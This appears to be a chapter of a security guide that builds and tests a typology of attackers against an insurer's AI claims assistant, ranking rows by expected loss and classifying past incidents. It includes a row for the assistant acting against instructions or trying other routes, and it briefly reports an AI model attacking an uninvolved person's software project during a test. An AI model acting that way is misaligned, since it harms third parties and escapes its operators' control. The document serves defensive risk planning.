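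Authority and access are easy to confuse. Authority is what the company has agreed to, and access is what the software allows. They differ whenever a company withdraws permission without changing the settings, and each such mismatch is a fault that someone can fix.

The authority field also makes up for a weakness in the intent field. "Coerced or compromised" covers both an engineer who was threatened and one whose password was stolen. In both cases, an honest person's access serves someone else's plan. But the threatened engineer still has authority and the thief has none, so they get different rows.

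"None" is for an AI agent that acts against instructions, and it leaves open whether the agent has intentions of its own.

Casey strongly recommends choosing attackers' attributes before their names, because people have preconceptions about a word such as "spy" and may overlook less obvious attackers. The insurer should therefore fill in each row's fields before naming it.

### From 360 combinations to twelve rows

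A complete list would be too long to use. The nine parties in the insurer's access table and its former staff make ten roles. With four intents, three levels of knowledge and three stages (data collection, training and deployment), there are

$$10 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 360$$

combinations. At ten minutes each, the analyst would need 60 hours to consider them all. If each of the other four fields had just two values, there would be 5,760.

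Intel's assessors used to consider internal spies with dozens of combinations of money and skill, which added days or weeks to an assessment. Intel then described a limited set of typical attackers and let each project adapt them. It later developed a method that, according to Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010), reduces the "immense number" of possible attacks to the most likely exposures.

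A simple rule for the insurer is to drop impossible combinations and merge those that call for the same controls. It should keep unlikely ones for now, because it can account for likelihood when it ranks the rows.

| Step | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| List everything | Ten roles, four intents, three levels of knowledge, three stages | 360 |
| Match intents to roles | "None" fits only the assistant, and "malicious" and "careless" don't fit it | 261 |
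| Keep only the highest level of knowledge for each role | A control that stops an informed attacker should also stop an ignorant one | 87 |
| Drop the stages that a role can't reach | The vendor, for example, never touches the running assistant | 56 |
| Combine those that call for the same controls | An honest customer who forwards a shop's doctored invoice needs the same control as a dishonest one | 12 |

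A combination counts as "impossible" only if the software prevents it. If a rule merely forbids it, the combination stays on the list. The insurer also has to be strict about what counts as the same controls. RAND's third level shows how a similar cost can be mistaken for a similar defence. For each row, the analyst should note which combinations were merged into it, so that a colleague can separate them if their controls later differ.

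### The insurer's typology

The last column of this table names the control that the insurer would have the least reason to keep if it deleted that row. Most rows need other controls too.

| Row | Attacker | Intent | Authority and access | Knowledge | Stage | Persistence and resources | Control that the row adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer or repair shop | Malicious, or careless when passing on someone else's document | May send in documents | Black-box | Collection, deployment | May try many versions; usually little money | Access to one customer's file at a time |
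| 2 | Careless claims handler | Careless | May open customers' files and decide claims | Grey-box | Collection, deployment | Repeats a convenient shortcut until someone offers a better one | An approved chatbot, and fewer approval requests |
| 3 | Dishonest claims handler | Malicious or coerced | Same as row 2 | Grey-box | Collection, deployment | Can wait months; usually acts alone | Comparing the files a handler opens with the claims he is working on |
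| 4 | Careless engineer | Careless | May change data, code, weights and prompt | White-box | All | None intended | Backups that engineers can't delete, and a refusal test after each fine-tuning |
| 5 | Malicious engineer | Malicious | Same as row 4 | White-box | All | Can spread a change over months | A second approver from another group |
| 6 | Coerced or recruited engineer | Coerced, or malicious if paid | Same as row 4 | White-box | All | Has an outsider's money and skill to draw on | A safe way to report threats and offers |
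| 7 | Thief with a staff login | Compromised | No authority, but the account owner's access | Up to white-box | All | Has to act before someone notices | A physical security key |
| 8 | Former employee with a live account | Any | No authority, but the old access | Up to white-box | All | Can return until someone closes the account | Comparing live accounts with the payroll |
| 9 | Vendor's staff who supply false labels | Malicious or careless | May label documents | Grey-box | Collection | Lasts as long as the contract | A second vendor that labels some of the same documents |
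| 10 | Intruder or saboteur at a supplier | Malicious or compromised | Can alter files that the insurer downloads | Grey-box | All | Often has only hours or days; may have money | Fixed versions, fingerprints and a week's delay |
| 11 | Cloud administrator or outside tester | Any | Contract permits some access; the full extent is unknown | Up to white-box | All | Varies | Access that expires, and logs that the insurer holds |
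| 12 | The assistant acting against instructions | None | May approve claims up to 500 euros | Its own instructions and tools | Deployment | May try another route; runs as many copies | A payment system that checks for required documents itself |

Row 9 groups a dishonest labeller with a negligent vendor. The insurer can detect bad labels from either by having a second vendor label some of the same documents. It only needs to know the cause before deciding whether to end the contract.

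### Ranking the rows

A simple way to rank the rows is by the loss that the insurer can expect from each in a year:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \text{times a year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{loss each time}$$

For careless people and the assistant, "success" means that the mistake or forbidden act causes a loss. All the ranges below are invented and describe the insurer before it adds any new controls. The last two columns give each row's rank if every figure is at the low end of its range and if every figure is at the high end.

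| Row | Times a year | Chance of success | Loss each time (euros) | Expected yearly loss (euros) | Place, low end | Place, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer or repair shop | 200–1,000 | 5–20% | 300–500 | 3,000–100,000 | 3 | 8 |
| 2. Careless handler | 100–400 | 1–5% | 5,000–20,000 | 5,000–400,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Dishonest handler | 0.5–3 | 40–80% | 4,000–50,000 | 800–120,000 | 7 | 7 |
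| 4. Careless engineer | 5–20 | 5–20% | 4,000–50,000 | 1,000–200,000 | 6 | 5 |
| 5. Malicious engineer | 0.01–0.1 | 50–90% | 100,000–2,000,000 | 500–180,000 | 8 | 6 |
| 6. Coerced or recruited engineer | 0.005–0.05 | 50–90% | 100,000–2,000,000 | 250–90,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 7. Thief with a staff login | 2–10 | 5–30% | 12,000–200,000 | 1,200–600,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 8. Former employee | 0.02–0.2 | 25–75% | 20,000–500,000 | 100–75,000 | 12 | 11 |
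| 9. Vendor's false labels | 0.1–1 | 10–50% | 15,000–100,000 | 150–50,000 | 11 | 12 |
| 10. Intruder at a supplier | 0.5–2 | 5–25% | 60,000–1,000,000 | 1,500–500,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 11. Cloud administrator or tester | 0.005–0.05 | 20–80% | 200,000–2,000,000 | 200–80,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 12. The assistant | 5,000–8,000 | 0.5–20% | 150–500 | 3,750–800,000 | 2 | 1 |

Dishonest customers fall from third place to eighth between the two columns, while the thief with a staff login rises from fifth to second. One row's figure could also be at the high end of its range while the others are at the low end. The smallest high figure in the table (50,000 euros) is ten times the largest low one (5,000 euros), so any of the twelve rows could come first.

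The table is more useful for deciding what to measure. The assistant's high figure depends mostly on the guess that it might wrongly approve up to 20% of claims that lack a required document. If the assistant passes the test on 300 such claims, the insurer can lower that guess to 1%. The assistant's highest expected loss then drops from 800,000 euros to 40,000, which moves it from first to last in the high-end column. No test of similar cost would measure how often the insurer's engineers turn malicious.

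Averages also don't show how large a single loss could be. At the high end, the assistant would lose 800,000 euros in 1,600 small payments, and finance would have months to notice. A malicious engineer who leaked every customer's file might cost two million at once, which could close a small company. The insurer should therefore keep a second ranking by largest single loss. Rows 5, 6 and 11 top that ranking, although none of them ranks above sixth in the table.

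An alternative to ranges is to ask experts which row in each pair is worse. With twelve rows, that takes 66 judgements. Breier and colleagues left pairwise comparisons out of their scoring method because users might have to supply too many inputs. Ranges need even more figures (72 here), but the insurer can replace them one at a time with measurements.

Past incidents can supply some of those measurements, though the counts are easy to misread. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' opinions against real incidents when it prepared this year's list for language-model applications. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough information to classify 6,639. In the final ranking, it gave the incidents a weight of one quarter and a vote by practitioners three quarters.

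Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to prevent it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because an attack can have a low count either because it is uncommon or because companies defend well against it. Misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong or misleading output that someone relies on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incident count.

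The insurer could make the same mistake with its own records. If it sees few stolen logins because staff use security keys, a ranking based on last year's incidents would put the thief near the bottom, and someone might propose cutting spending on the keys. The analyst should estimate each frequency twice, with the present controls and without them. The insurer can then use the first estimate to decide where to spend more and the second to decide which controls it must keep.

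### Three tests

Before the insurer relies on the typology, it should find out whether two people classify the same incidents alike. Each of them gets the same written accounts and works alone. Some of their agreement will be due to chance, which Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of incidents on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 16 of 20 incidents and would agree on 15% by chance. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.76, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 20 incidents, this estimate is rough, and one more disagreement would lower it to 0.71.

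The disagreements are more informative than the score. If the two differ only about intent, the accounts may not include a motive. If they differ about authority, the definition probably needs revising. Settling such questions early helped Intel. Before it had a library, people kept renegotiating the definitions during a project, which Casey calls "threat creep".

The typology should also have a row for every recent incident. The best test uses incidents that nobody consulted while writing the rows, taken from several sources. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It reports several that ATLAS did not cover, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, so an analyst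 who had checked a typology only against ATLAS would have missed them.

Even if 30 incidents all fit a row in the typology, up to about 10% of similar incidents might still not fit. A row called "other" would make the test impossible to fail, so the typology shouldn't have one. Public reports leave out most quiet thefts and small mistakes, so the insurer should add near misses from its own help desk.

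Finally, each row should change at least one control. The analyst can check this by asking what the insurer would stop doing if the row were removed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a similar test for their list of 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI models. Among other things, each entry had to be feasible, require different security measures from the other entries and be clearly distinguishable to security professionals. A row for customers whose surnames begin with M would be feasible and clear, but it wouldn't change any controls.

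Row 6 passes narrowly. Two-person approval already covers much of what a coerced engineer might do, so deleting the row would remove only the safe way to report threats. The row should stay because providing that takes few resources and could stop an attack before it starts.

### Four incidents

**Wang and the old server cluster.** When Wang deleted another department's folder, he still had access to the old cluster but no longer had authority to use it, which matches the fields of row 8. But the row's name is wrong for him because he was still an employee, and its control, comparing live accounts with the payroll, would have missed him for the same reason. The insurer should rename the row "Person whose permission has ended but whose account still works" and compare accounts with each person's current duties as well as with the payroll.

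xAI did not name the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 or give a motive, so the change could belong in any of rows 4 to 7. Two people classifying it would probably disagree if they had to choose one row, and neither would have good grounds for their choice. They should write "rows 4–7, intent unknown". The insurer can still act on that, because requiring a second person to approve prompt changes would help with all four.

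The October attack on LiteLLM involved both an employee who published a master key by mistake and an attacker who later used it. Two people classifying it might disagree, one choosing a row for the mistake and the other a row for the attack, so they should classify each party separately. The attacker belongs in row 10. The insurer can't supervise LiteLLM's staff, so a separate row for the supplier's careless employee would add no control. The week's delay in row 10 already covers the result of his mistake.

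Claude Mythos 5's attack on an uninvolved person's software project in the July 2026 test belongs in row 12, and the faulty task descriptions belong in row 4. The control in row 12, a payment system that checks for documents, would not have protected the project's maintainer because it protects only the insurer's money. The row also needs a control that lets the assistant connect only to the addresses it needs for claims.

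All four incidents fit a row, but two of them showed that a row had the wrong control. Anyone classifying an incident should therefore record the row number and also check whether the control in that row would have prevented the harm.

### Objections to a longer list

Twelve rows may be too many to keep in mind. The typology has 96 cells to fill in and keep up to date, and busy managers may not read them. CSIAC's *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* argues that people outside security can't reasonably learn every threat term and need a smaller shared set.

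Only the analyst needs all twelve rows. The finance department could receive only rows 1, 3 and 12, which cover the people and software most likely to cause false payments, along with the two or three things it has to check. There is also some evidence that a ready-made list saves time. Casey reports that the library cut the time for a risk assessment by an estimated 30% in one Intel project, and Casey's 2015 paper puts the saving at 60%. These are Intel's own figures, and they don't measure whether the faster assessments found more attackers.

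Spies and saboteurs may also draw attention away from ordinary mistakes. Before it had a threat agent library, Intel noticed that the attackers who got the most publicity received too much of the budget, and called this the "TV news effect". A typology could make this worse if people remember only its most dramatic rows. Ranking careless handlers alongside malicious engineers helps, because anyone who wants to spend more on defending against the engineers has to explain why.

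Defences against the two groups also compete for money less than it seems. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could use several methods, including exposed passwords, wrong settings and former employees. These methods work mainly because of the defender's own mistakes. Correcting those mistakes also hinders skilled attackers, so the insurer should first pay for controls that help against attackers in several rows. For example, a payment limit under finance's control helps against dishonest customers, dishonest handlers, engineers, thieves and the assistant.

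Any such list will also go out of date, and techniques change particularly fast. Cunningham and Dotter report that a single phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, and that MITRE now updates it monthly. OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in one edition.

Types of attacker change more slowly. Casey found that their attributes generally stay the same while the strength of the threat varies, so Intel reviewed its ratings every six months. The reckless, untrained and disgruntled employees in Intel's 2007 library are still recognisable. But Intel had to add a field for motivation eight years later, and the library has no type for an AI agent, so the types and fields need revision as well as the ratings.

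The insurer could review its ratings twice a year, as Intel did, and review the rows whenever an incident doesn't fit them, a new supplier arrives or the assistant gains a new power. It should also review the rows if the assistant is retrained on its own decisions, because row 12 would then need "collection" among its stages and a control on the labels as well as the payments.
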